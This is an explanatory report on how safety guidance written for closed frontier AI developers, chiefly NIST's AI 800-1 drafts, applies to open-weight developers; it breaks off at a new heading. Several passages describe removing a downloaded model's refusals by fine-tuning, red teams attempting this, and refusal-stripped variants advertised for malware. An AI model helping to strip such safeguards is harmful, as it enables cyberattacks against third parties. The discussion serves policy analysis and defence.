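# Open-source AI developers and safety guidance written for closed frontier developers

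## What separates open and closed AI developers, and who writes guidance for them?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on servers that its developer or a partner controls, and people can use it only through a service such as a chat app. The distinction matters for safety because most published advice on managing the dangers of powerful models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, rests on the assumption that the developer runs the service. Such a developer can monitor requests, block abusers or take the model down. Developers that publish their weights give up much of that control. They include some of the world's largest companies, as well as universities, non-profits and start-ups.

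An open developer may be unable to follow a piece of guidance because of open release, the developer's size or the guidance's wording. Even a company as rich as Amazon cannot recall a model file from a stranger's computer. A university laboratory may be unable to pay for a long series of safety tests, even though open release does not prevent it from running them. Sometimes a drafter has stated a sensible aim in terms that only a service operator can meet, and rewording the guidance would solve the problem.

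### Weights, APIs and fine-tuning

A language model is in practice a large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. The file can be several hundred gigabytes, as AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* explains, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model without asking its developer for anything.

With an application programming interface (API), the customer's software sends a request over the internet, and the provider's computers run the model and return the answer. The model's weights stay on the provider's computers. Because all the traffic passes through those computers, the provider can filter requests and answers, keep logs and refuse customers.

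Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour, usually with far fewer examples than the original training used. One common method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers. According to AI Central, such methods let an organisation adapt a general model to a special task in hours on a single high-end graphics processor (GPU). Some closed developers sell fine-tuning through an API, so they run the training themselves and can inspect the examples. Someone who downloads a model can fine-tune it without anyone inspecting the examples, and can use the same procedure to remove the model's trained refusals.

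### Release methods and the G7 labels

AI models range from those that people can use only through an app to those whose components are all public, with several arrangements in between. The G7 digital and technology ministers (2026), meeting in Paris on 29 May, adopted labels for the open end of this range. Their text came out of a three-month partnership with the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software.

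| Release method | What users receive | G7 label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| App only | A finished product, such as a chat window | None | A consumer chatbot |
| API | Answers from a model on someone else's servers | None | GPT-5.5 |
| Weights with restrictions | Weights and the code to run them, under a licence that limits use | Weights Available AI | Kimi K3 |
| Weights without restrictions | Weights and the code to run them, under an open-source licence | Open Weights AI | OpenAI's gpt-oss |
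| Open source | Training code as well, plus the training data or, where sharing is impossible, a detailed account of it | Open Source AI, or Open Source AI with Open Data if all the data is public | OLMo |

The ministers wrote that openness "is not binary". They objected that if AI is simply divided into open and closed, the word "open" covers very different offers, and a company can imply that it has released more than it has, which they called open washing. They asked anyone who describes an AI as open to state which components are available and under what restrictions.

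Recent releases support the complaint. The licence for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, requires companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use if their group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credits Moonshot with never calling this open source. K3 does not meet even the G7's definition of "Open Weights". Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, counted 16 notable open releases by September 2026 and found none that met the Open Source Initiative's requirement on training data, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Specialists also disagree about how to classify individual models. The research group Epoch AI lists Google's Gemma 4 as open weights with restricted use, while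 AI Central reports that Google released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence.

For misuse, though, there is a sharp divide between models whose weights have been released and those whose weights have not. All four G7 labels describe models with released weights. Also publishing the training data changes what researchers can study and rebuild, but doesn't affect whether the developer can switch the model off. A restrictive licence gives the developer a legal claim against people who break it, if it can find them, but no technical means of stopping them.

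### What a developer can still do after release

On 1 December 2026, Amazon announced Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters. Customers can either call it through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, or download the weights from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*.

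Suppose someone uses Ergo to write malicious software. On Bedrock, the requests pass through Amazon's machines, so Amazon can in principle detect the pattern and close the account. If Amazon finds a flaw in the model, it can put a corrected version behind the same address, and customers get it with their next request. It can also withdraw Ergo from the service. If the person runs a downloaded copy instead, Amazon sees no requests and has no account to close. Amazon can post a corrected file on Hugging Face, but users can keep the flawed one, and copies elsewhere still work even if Amazon deletes the original. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers permanently lose these options once the weights are public.

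A company that hosts a model does not necessarily use all the control it has. Amazon advertises Ergo on Bedrock with zero operator access and zero data retention, which means it does not store prompts or answers. Automatic checks can still run while a request is being processed, but an investigator presumably could not review the logs a month later.

Kimi K3 went from closed to open in eleven days. Moonshot unveiled it on 16 July 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, and published the weights on 27 July. Until then, Moonshot could still have withheld them. By the day of the release, seven providers were offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts, and Willison found that most of them charged the same price as Moonshot. A customer whom Moonshot bans can switch to another provider. Those providers can monitor and block their own customers, but they did not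 train the model.

According to AISI, open weights let users keep their data private and build on a model that no provider can change or retire. When Anthropic retired two Claude models from its API, every application that depended on them had to migrate or break, as AI Central notes. But organisations that run a model themselves have to handle its security, software updates and legal compliance, which is part of the reason many businesses still prefer closed systems, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*.

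### Kinds of open developer

Developers that publish model weights include large companies such as Amazon and Chinese laboratories such as Moonshot. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit in Seattle, makes OLMo and releases the training data, training code and evaluation methods along with the weights. Universities also publish weights. In September 2025, the Swiss federal institutes of technology in Zurich and Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released a language model called Apertus.

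These organisations share a release method but little else. Amazon has far more money for lawyers, security staff and outside testers than any university group. OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models closed but publish the weights of smaller ones, so one company can be both an open and a closed developer. Openness is therefore best treated as a property of each release, and size as a property of the organisation. For example, a small firm that sells access to its model only through an API faces the usual problems of small firms but not those of open release.

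A small developer can also build a large model. Moonshot is a start-up, but Willison reports that its K3 model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about two and a half times as many as Ergo. Laws tend to measure models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Epoch AI puts Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10^24 operations and the closed GPT-5 at about 6.6 × 10^25, though it marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative.

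### How capable open-weight models are, and who uses them

As of late 2026, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the scores of leading open models on a general capability index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Closed developers may have had models this strong before releasing them, so the true gap could be longer.

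Other estimates of the general gap are close to this. Epoch AI put it at an average of four months in May 2026, and Mozilla put it at 4.4 months in September, based on the length of task that a model can complete half the time. It is harder to say whether the gap is closing. Mozilla calculates that open models are improving faster than closed ones, but Epoch AI's estimate was lower in October 2025, at around three months. Raschka's figures rise and fall. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when its weights came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

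The gap looks larger in cyber capabilities. AISI found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, using a different index, estimated a gap of six to seven months on 16 October. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to repair weaknesses before similar abilities spread without the same safeguards.

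All these comparisons concern the largest open models, which few people can run at home. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it calls for 64 or more specialised processors. Tom's Hardware reports that, on the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the overall leader, and the best that fits on one GPU scored 23 points below. Most people who use K3 therefore rent it from a host, which can see what they do with it.

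Use has grown quickly. Companies measure it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

- On Vercel's AI Gateway, a service through which software teams reach many models, open-weight models handled 56% of tokens in August 2026, up from 13% in April. They accounted for only 14% of spending, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*.
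- Among enterprises in an index by the data company Databricks, the open-weight share of tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November, as reported by Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*.
- On OpenRouter, eight of the ten most-used models in August were open-weight, by Mozilla's count, and seven of the ten were both open-weight and Chinese. In the week to 22 November Chinese models handled about 111 of 210 trillion tokens there, a figure from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) that sorts models by country and so includes some closed ones.

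Each platform serves a different kind of customer, and none of these numbers is a share of the whole market. Mozilla found in July that 73% of large enterprises had adopted closed AI and 57% used open models. Gateway figures also exclude every copy that runs on private machines, and the models' developers cannot count those copies either.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. If a model repeats dangerous instructions that anyone can find with a search engine, its marginal risk is low, even if the answer looks alarming. Applying the idea requires a baseline, and people who disagree about open release often have different baselines in mind.

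In government tests, Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model people could already download, but trailed the leading American closed models by a wide margin. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran K3 on ExploitBench, which NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes as a test of building complete exploits from known vulnerabilities. K3 scored 32.2%. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, and the American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

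K3 adds a moderate amount of capability over GLM-5.2 and none over the closed models. But the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The public versions have those safeguards on, while K3's safeguards did not block the attacks. For a criminal whom the closed models' safeguards would stop, K3 therefore adds more capability than the scores indicate. How much more depends on how often those safeguards stop people, which the test did not measure.

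The baseline also changes with each release. Once K3 is out, the next open model is compared with it, so a series of releases that each add little risk can add a great deal together. Epoch AI reported that in October 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each. A fair calculation would also count defensive uses, such as Hugging Face's use of open-weight models in July to respond to an attack by OpenAI's models.

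### Guidance, technical standards and law

Voluntary guidance is advice that its publisher cannot enforce. The G7 openness text, a self-described non-binding reference, is an example. A technical standard is a document that a recognised body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, agrees through a formal committee process. It is precise enough for an auditor to check compliance. Following a standard is also voluntary unless a contract or a law requires it. A law binds everyone within its scope, and a regulator or court can penalise those who break it.

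Governments, international groups and companies all write guidance for AI developers. The central body in the United States is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that houses CAISI. Under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, developers describe how they manage risk. Ministers welcomed a revised version at the Paris meeting, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities*. Companies also write their own rules, and twelve published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The most capable models on AISI's cyber tests have consistently been closed, so advice about the most capable models unsurprisingly describes what closed developers do.

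Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law. Guidance can also become binding through contracts, well before a legislature acts. A bank or government department that buys an AI system can require its supplier to follow NIST's recommendations, and a supplier that ignores them is then in breach of contract.

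Published guidance can also affect open developers through negligence cases, in which a judge or jury decides whether the developer took reasonable care. A claimant can cite the guidance as evidence of what careful developers do. This evidence is not conclusive, but an open developer that skipped a recommended practice would have to persuade the court that it could not follow the practice or that something else served the same purpose.

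Legislators can also write existing guidance into law. In 2025 Texas passed an AI law that gives companies a defence if they discover their own violations through internal review and substantially comply with NIST's voluntary risk management profile for generative AI or a comparable recognised framework.

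## Which practices in the main US guidance can an open-weight developer not follow?

The main US guidance on preventing misuse of powerful AI models is NIST AI 800-1, written by the US AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST that became CAISI in June 2025. The institute published two drafts for comment. The first, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), contains 21 practices, and an open-weight developer can follow most of them. Three become partly or wholly impossible once anyone can download the weights: putting safeguards around the model, monitoring how people use it, and responding to misuse. Three others, on preventing theft, lose most of their purpose.

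The guidance stems from an executive order President Biden signed in October 2023. The guidance covers "dual-use foundation models", which the order defines as broadly applicable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that do well, or could easily be modified to do well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. A model with seven billion parameters falls outside the definition. Kimi K3 and Ergo are large enough, but someone would still have to judge whether their abilities are dangerous enough. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in Oxford, found this part of the definition vague. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models of the required size. They thought few if any of these posed serious risks, but that companies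 unsure whether the definition covered their models might be too cautious.

The draft sets seven objectives, each with several practices and more detailed recommendations. A developer can replace a practice if it documents the alternative and explains why the alternative works at least as well. NIST (2024) invited comments until 9 September 2024 and asked how the guidance could better reflect differences in risk between release methods. For a developer that publishes its weights, the 21 practices fall into four groups.

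| For an open-weight developer | Practices in the July 2024 draft |
|---|---|
| Partly or wholly impossible after release | Safeguards that run in a service (5.2), monitoring for misuse (6.1), restricting access in response to misuse (6.2) |
| Beside the point after release | Assessing the risk of theft, weighing it before development, and security against it (3.1 to 3.3) |
| Possible, sometimes at high cost | Forecasting misuse (1.1 to 1.3), planning (2.1, 2.2), capability tests and red teams (4.1, 4.2), the release decision (5.1, 5.3), protection for staff who report problems (6.3), bounties (6.5), incident reports (7.3) |
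| Easier than for a closed developer | Safe harbours for outside researchers (6.4), transparency reports (7.1), disclosure to independent parties (7.2) |

### Planning before training

Objective 1 is to anticipate misuse. The developer lists threat profiles, each describing a kind of attacker, a harmful task and the model abilities that would help with it. It then estimates the harm, including how much the model would add to the tools the attacker already has. Before training, it predicts the model's abilities by comparing it with existing models. Under Objective 2, the developer decides how much misuse risk is unacceptable and plans how to stay below that level.

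None of this requires running a service. A university laboratory that plans a model with 70 billion parameters can download a published model of similar size and test it. But its forecast has to cover more possibilities than a closed developer's, because users can retrain the model, connect it to other tools and keep it for years. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open AI, objected that open developers would struggle to anticipate every misuse. It accepted that they "can and should" identify the most significant ones, which is close to what the draft recommends. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body with nearly 400 member companies, argued that a model's degree of openness affects how well anyone can foresee its misuse, and that the institute had treated models as too much alike (SIIA, 2024).

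Expertise is likely to be a bigger obstacle for many developers. The institute acknowledged that information about chemical and biological weapons may be closely guarded, and that developers may lack both the right staff and a way to reach outside experts. This problem comes from a developer's size and connections, so a start-up that offers its model only through an API has it too.

### Preventing theft

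Objective 3 is to prevent theft of the weights or other information that would let someone recreate the model. The developer assesses who might try to steal it, compares the risk with its own limits before building something more capable, and maintains suitable security. A developer about to post the weights on Hugging Face gains little from these steps.

Several commenters took the objective as evidence that the institute had forgotten about open models or disapproved of them. Ball (2024), in *Comment on NIST/AISI AI 800-1*, argued that the objective treats weights as a closely guarded secret and so makes publication look like a failure. Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, wrote in a personal capacity. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) warned that measures against theft assume a proprietary developer with one central place to secure,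 and that applying them to everyone could effectively shut down many open-source projects. Jung (2024), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, from a technology policy think tank, found it unclear how, or even whether, open developers could comply.

The draft does not support the strongest version of this complaint. Objective 3 applies only "where doing so is necessary to manage misuse risk", and the advice against developing a model without adequate protection covers only models that rely on confidentiality for their safety. That excludes models whose developers have good reason to think the weights are safe to publish. But readers could easily miss this exception, because the objective's title does not mention it. Practice 3.2 also omits it when telling developers to adjust or halt development until they have the risk of theft under control. Better wording could solve this problem, and the AI Alliance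 asked NIST to state that the emphasis on confidentiality concerns proprietary models.

Open developers also have some reason to protect weights before release. Testing may show that a model is more dangerous than expected, and the developer may decide to withhold it, but this achieves little if someone has already stolen the weights. For example, Moonshot could still have withheld Kimi K3 after announcing it, but only if the weights were secure. Companies that publish only some of their models, such as OpenAI and Google, need lasting protection for the rest.

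### Testing the model

Objective 4 is to measure the risk of misuse. Practice 4.1 covers tests of dangerous abilities, and several of its recommendations help developers with little money. They can start with cheap automated tests and pay for more precise ones only if the results are worrying or inconclusive. If a new model closely resembles one with known risks, they may be able to rely on the earlier model's results. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also recommended assessing what an attacker could do with the weights themselves, which is the right test for an open release.

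Practice 4.2 is more demanding. A developer that claims attackers are unlikely to succeed should show that a well-resourced red team, a group of independent outside experts who act as attackers, tried and failed. The developer should also compare the team's skills, money and time with those of a real attacker and give the team extra help if it falls short.

For an API model, the red team tries to get harmful answers past the refusals and filters. For an open-weight model, it should also try to remove the refusals by fine-tuning, because real attackers can do so. If the team succeeds, the developer can no longer rely on refusals to limit the risk and needs evidence that the model lacks dangerous abilities. The results also have to stay valid for longer, because the developer cannot fix copies that people already have. The institute recommended stating how long a red-team result should hold,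 taking into account attack methods that become public during that time.

Some commenters wanted even more testing. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (2024) recommended testing models as parts of AI agents that can act over time, such as one that finds and exploits software flaws without human help. The Center for Democracy & Technology and Data & Society (2024), two non-profits that study technology's effects on society, wanted subject experts on red teams and tests in realistic conditions. An open developer can do all of this if it can afford to. SIIA doubted that the initial developer can measure misuse risk well, since the risk depends heavily on who uses the model and how.

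### Deciding whether to release

Objective 5 is to widen access to a model "only when misuse risks are adequately managed". The developer first assesses how a planned release through an app, an API or downloadable weights would change the risk. It then adds safeguards in proportion to that risk and goes ahead only if the remaining risk is within its own limits. Otherwise it should consider modifying, delaying or cancelling the release. The institute warned that sharing weights can significantly limit a developer's options for monitoring and responding to misuse.

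Jung called these practices "flatly hostile" to open models. SIIA said they would be extremely difficult for any developer to follow and "even harder (if not impossible)" for an open one. It expected people to take managing risk to mean reducing the chance of harm to zero.

The draft sets no such standard. Each developer chooses its own limit, and the institute advised developers to weigh a model's benefits when choosing it. A developer whose model has no dangerous abilities can publish the weights and still meet the objective. But if a model has dangerous abilities and its only safeguards are refusals that users can remove, its developer could not honestly conclude that the safeguards manage the risk after release. However the objective is worded, that developer would have to show that the model adds little to what attackers can already do, or that other protections would prevent the harm.

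An appendix lists 14 example safeguards. Ball judged nine fully incompatible with open-source AI and said one seemed to caution against releasing weights at all. The remaining four apply before deployment, and are presumably the three measures for safer training and the option of stopping development.

Ball's count is right about the main pattern but too strict about some of the nine. Five of them need continuing control over the model:

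- detecting attempted misuse
- blocking harmful requests and the people who make them
- limiting use to safer users and settings
- withdrawing the model or returning to an earlier version
- restricting particular capabilities

An open developer can do these things on its own API but cannot enforce them on downloaded copies. It can follow three other practices before release: opening access gradually, restricting the model to essential staff and limiting which employees can reach the weights. The ninth practice concerns whether to offer fine-tuning through an API, which matters little once anyone can fine-tune a downloaded copy.

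Ball also hoped that later versions would cover methods that make safeguards harder to remove by fine-tuning, though the institute had already included these methods among the training measures. For Objective 5, the AI Alliance proposed that open developers do red-teaming and safety fine-tuning before release, and give user guides and safety tools to the people who adapt their models.

### Monitoring and responding to misuse

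Open developers have the most trouble with Objective 6. Under Practice 6.1, developers monitor APIs, websites and other distribution channels, build or buy systems that detect misuse automatically, and check that they work. They also ask outside companies that offer the model to monitor it and share what they learn.

Amazon could do much of this monitoring for Ergo on Bedrock, and Moonshot could ask Kimi K3's other hosts to report abuse, but neither can monitor private copies. The draft's glossary adds to the problem by counting "public release of the model weights" as a distribution channel. If the practice is read literally, developers should monitor downloads the same way they monitor an API.

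The AI Alliance objected that the institute expected developers to withdraw access to their models, monitor their use and moderate their behaviour after release. It said this conflicts with the nature of open models, which are valuable partly because no one controls them centrally. It also said that developers would have to get involved in the operations of independent businesses, and that others could do some of these tasks more easily.

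The institute had partly anticipated the objection. Practice 6.1 begins with "where possible", and its sixth recommendation covers attackers who avoid monitoring by running the model themselves, "such as when its weights are widely available". In those cases, the institute advises developers to consider other ways to detect patterns of malicious behaviour. Practice 6.2 lists restricting access as a possible response to misuse, but where the weights are public and this may not work, the institute advises developers to plan how each incident will affect their later models and releases.

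With these allowances, the draft does not require open developers to do the impossible. But the institute gave no examples of the other ways to detect misuse, so an open developer would know that the usual method did not apply but not what to do instead. The AI Alliance suggested channels for users to report harmful outputs, bounties for people who find security flaws, and a commitment to fix problems as they arise. These are workable, but they produce much less information than monitoring, partly because a user who is writing malicious software has no reason to report it.

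The rest of the objective is mostly feasible. Protecting employees who report problems does not depend on how a model is released, and a bounty programme costs money whoever runs it. Practice 6.4 is easier for open developers. It includes a promise not to sue outside researchers who act in good faith or restrict their accounts, and a suggestion to give vetted researchers versions of the model with fewer safeguards. Researchers who download a model have no account to lose and can remove its safeguards themselves. A promise not to sue can still be useful if the licence restricts what they may do.

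### Transparency

Objective 7 is to tell the public and other interested parties how the developer manages misuse risk. The developer's transparency reports cover test methods and results, safeguards, training data, internal decision-making, and advice for companies that build on the model.

Open release makes many of these reports easier to check. If a developer publishes a test score, anyone with suitable hardware can run the same test on the same model, which outsiders often cannot do with a closed model unless its developer gives them access. The AI Alliance pointed out that many of the transparency methods in the draft, including public evaluation suites and a transparency index, are already available for open models. Ball noted that on the day the draft appeared, NIST also released a model evaluation tool that works only on open-source models.

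An open-weight developer still has to write a transparency report, because the published weights do not show what data the developer used, which dangers it tested for or who approved the release.

Incident reporting is harder for open developers. Under Practice 7.3, developers share verified cases of misuse with incident databases. A company that runs an API can find many cases in its own records, but the AI Alliance said that an open developer may have to search news reports and social media. SIIA worried that detailed reports could guide attackers and expose companies to lawsuits. The institute had allowed developers to leave out details that would make safeguards ineffective. This exception matters more for open models, because attackers can keep using a published weakness on every existing copy.

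The Center for Democracy & Technology and Data & Society wanted developers to warn others that their safeguards might not work after a model is adapted. They also pointed out that an initial developer's tests may reveal little about the risks of a finished product. For example, a model's tendency to flatter users might matter in a political persuasion tool but hardly at all in an app that sets reminders. An open-weight developer can include such warnings with little effort, and they may be the only safety information that reaches someone who downloads the model.

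### Marginal risk and shared responsibility

Many commenters wanted the institute to adopt the idea of marginal risk. On 30 July 2024, four days after the draft appeared, another agency in the same government department published a report on open-weight models. This was the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). As Jung recounts, it recommended comparing the additional risks and benefits of open weights with those of closed models and other technologies. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. ICLE lists the agency's three conditions for counting a risk or benefit as marginal:

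- it differs in size between open and closed models
- it is greater than the risk or benefit from non-AI technologies or other AI models
- it comes from future models, beyond those already released

Jung argued that the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft ignored marginal risk assessment and mentioned the benefits of openness only in a footnote on the last page. The claim about benefits is wrong, because Practice 2.1 recommends that developers "weigh potential benefits against the misuse risks". Practice 1.2 also has developers compare the model's help to an attacker with "alternative resources", including other models, which is effectively a marginal risk assessment. Jung has a better case on Objective 5, which describes the dangers of publishing weights without mentioning the benefits. A developer would have to remember to include the benefits from its earlier planning.

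The Princeton researchers wanted marginal risk to guide the release decision directly. They suggested that if a new model adds little to existing dangers, its developer consider alternatives to delaying its release, such as helping potential targets defend themselves. Software companies could get early access to the model to find and fix flaws in their code, and social media platforms could get tools that detect machine-written posts. These measures suit open developers because they do not depend on controlling the model after release. The researchers acknowledged that sophisticated attackers could avoid detection by using open-weight models, but thought the tools would still catch less capable attackers.

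Another objection was that the institute had put too much responsibility on the initial developer. ICLE cited the legal principle of the least-cost avoider, which makes whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost responsible for preventing it. For an open model, that might be the company that hosts it or builds an app with it. SIIA and the AI Alliance also wanted guidance for these downstream actors. The argument is strong for monitoring, since a host can see requests that the initial developer cannot. It is weaker for testing and safer training, because only the initial developer can filter the original training data or decide not to publish the weights.

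The draft contains no rules on liability, although ICLE described it as a broad liability framework. SIIA worried, more realistically, that legislators might write the practices into law, as Colorado had done with other NIST guidance.

The commenters disagreed about the remedy. Jung wanted separate documents for open and closed models, while the AI Alliance preferred wording that suits both. ITIF's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), submitted by the think tank's Center for Data Innovation, recommended tailoring the guidelines to each type. Schuett and colleagues also wanted to treat open developers differently, but more strictly in some respects. They recommended that open developers consider other release methods, assess risks more extensively before publishing highly capable models, and withhold any model more capable than all existing ones.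 The last recommendation would not have applied to Kimi K3, which trailed the leading closed models.

Schuett and colleagues wanted lighter practices for developers of less capable models. They suggested a threshold of 10^26 training operations, though they called compute an imperfect measure of capability. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 and even GPT-5 were trained with less compute than that.

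### What changed in January 2025

The U.S. AI Safety Institute released a revised draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* on 15 January 2025, after more than 70 experts had responded to the first. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists "Addressing Open Models" among the main changes and says the aim was to make the guidelines proportionate and useful for open developers. The table compares the July draft with the January one.

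| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | "Guidelines" | "Voluntary guidelines" |
| Risks in scope | Deliberate misuse, with a comparison to attackers' existing tools in Practice 1.2 | The additional or new misuse risk that a model introduces, which the text calls marginal risk |
| Size of developer | No general allowance | Implementation may vary with the developer's size and resources |
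| Other actors | Mentions them but does not focus on them | Suggests roles for eight kinds of actor |
| Objective 3 | "Manage the risks of model theft", with an exception in the text | "Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary)" |
| Red teams | Rely on independent outside experts | Independence is one of several factors, and teams should have adequate resources "to the extent possible" |
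| Objective 5 | Widen access only when risks are within the developer's limits; otherwise modify, delay or cancel | Base the decision on available safeguards and how well they work; otherwise modify or delay |
| Practice 6.1 | Monitor "where possible", and consider other methods if weights are widely available | Account for differences in deployment, and work with platforms, cloud companies, researchers and police |
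| Practice 6.2 | If public weights make it hard to reduce access, plan how misuse will affect later decisions | Same advice, without mentioning weights |
| Misuse reports in Appendix B | No specific measure for open weights | Keep a feedback channel, and work with hosting platforms against versions intended for misuse |
| Staged release in Appendix B | Expand access gradually, and consider when publishing weights is appropriate | Consider offering the model through an API before publishing the weights |

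The new title for Objective 3 mainly makes an existing exception easier to see. The definition of unauthorised access also helps, because someone who downloads published weights has the developer's permission.

The change in scope is more substantial. Marginal risk went from being one part of a larger assessment in the July draft to determining which risks the guidance covered in the January draft. But the January draft leaves the choice of baseline to developers. It mentions existing models and other digital tools but doesn't specify how to count closed models with working safeguards.

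The eight kinds of actor are compute providers; model hosting platforms; downstream adapters, app developers and deployers; distribution platforms such as app stores; outside evaluators and auditors; academics and other external researchers; government agencies; and users and the public. Hosting platforms, for instance, can reduce misuse through their terms of service and set up systems to monitor and report it. This partly answers the complaint that initial developers are overburdened, although hosting platforms are not obliged to help.

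The feedback channel gives open developers a concrete task, whereas the first draft contained only a general instruction to consider other methods. For example, if someone uploads a version of an open model with its refusals removed and advertises it for writing malware, the developer may learn of it from a user and ask Hugging Face to take it down. Removal would make the version harder to find, but people who already had it could keep using it.

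The AI Alliance said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. But contrary to what several commenters had wanted, Practice 2.1 no longer has developers weigh a model's benefits when they set limits on risk. It refers instead to the costs and benefits of planned mitigations, and mentions expected benefits only as a factor that might change how much risk the organisation tolerates.

### What still did not fit

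Monitoring remained the largest problem. Under the revised Practice 6.1, developers should still monitor distribution channels and build or buy automated detection systems, and the definition of a distribution channel still includes public release of the weights. An open developer could do less under the advice to account for different deployments, but the revision removed the words "where possible" and the recommendation that such developers consider alternatives to direct monitoring.

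An open developer could instead use the general allowance for alternative practices. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested that developers who do this explain why their alternative is at least as effective as the original practice. An honest developer could not say that of a feedback channel, which is less effective than monitoring every request to an API. In this respect, the July draft suited open developers better.

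The revised Appendix B still includes safeguards that a developer cannot apply after publishing a model's weights, such as blocking users, returning everyone to an earlier version and withdrawing the model. The appendix has a separate entry for openly available weights, but does not mark which of the other measures an open developer can disregard. Jung had asked NIST to at least mark those measures if it would not write two documents.

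Staged release is possible but has limits. A small laboratory may not have the computers or staff to run a public API, and would then need a partner. The API stage would also miss some forms of misuse, because people can do things with the weights that they can't do by sending requests. But it could reveal unexpected abilities and common ways around the refusals while the developer could still decide not to publish the weights.

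The red-team recommendations are less strict than before, but an open model still needs tests that reflect what attackers can do with its weights. Only one sentence in the draft allows for differences in developers' size and resources. It does not say which practices a university could simplify, or whether a small developer with a highly capable model should get the same allowance as one with a weaker model.

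The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) called the new draft "a marked improvement" and welcomed the recommendations for other actors. It still wanted more use of independent experts throughout the process, from threat profiles to tests before deployment, which would raise costs for small organisations. It also suggested that hosting platforms such as Hugging Face set norms for documenting how developers manage misuse risk, as they had already done for describing models. A shared format could save small developers from inventing their own.

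The organisation's third request, on privacy, warned against monitoring that gives developers indiscriminate access to users' conversations and recommended methods that show them only anonymous, aggregated information. Such methods would improve monitoring on APIs but would not extend it to downloaded models, and keeping conversations from the developer is one reason to download a model.

The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) also praised the expanded supply chain guidance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) was another response to the second round.

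### The draft under CAISI

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, five days after the second draft appeared, but the consultation continued. The draft also cited a federal law on AI and a national security memorandum from October 2024. NIST was still inviting comments when it updated its web page on 4 February, and the comment period closed on 15 March.

The institute became CAISI in June. A March 2026 note on Werner (2024), *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, described the guidance as an active initiative as of 14 August 2025. That suggests the guidance survived the renaming, but it is weak evidence of what has happened since. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology policy, records the two consultations. Neither source shows whether CAISI later completed, replaced or abandoned the document, or whether it has issued newer guidance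 that covers open weights.

CAISI has continued to work on open-weight models in other ways, including by testing Kimi K3 jointly with the UK's AISI. Such tests measure a finished model but provide no guidance on what its developer should do before publishing the next one.

The document's status affects how much weight it would carry in a negligence case. An open developer accused of ignoring it could reply that NIST had published it for comment and had revised the practices after open developers objected.

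## Can open-weight developers manage misuse risk by other means?

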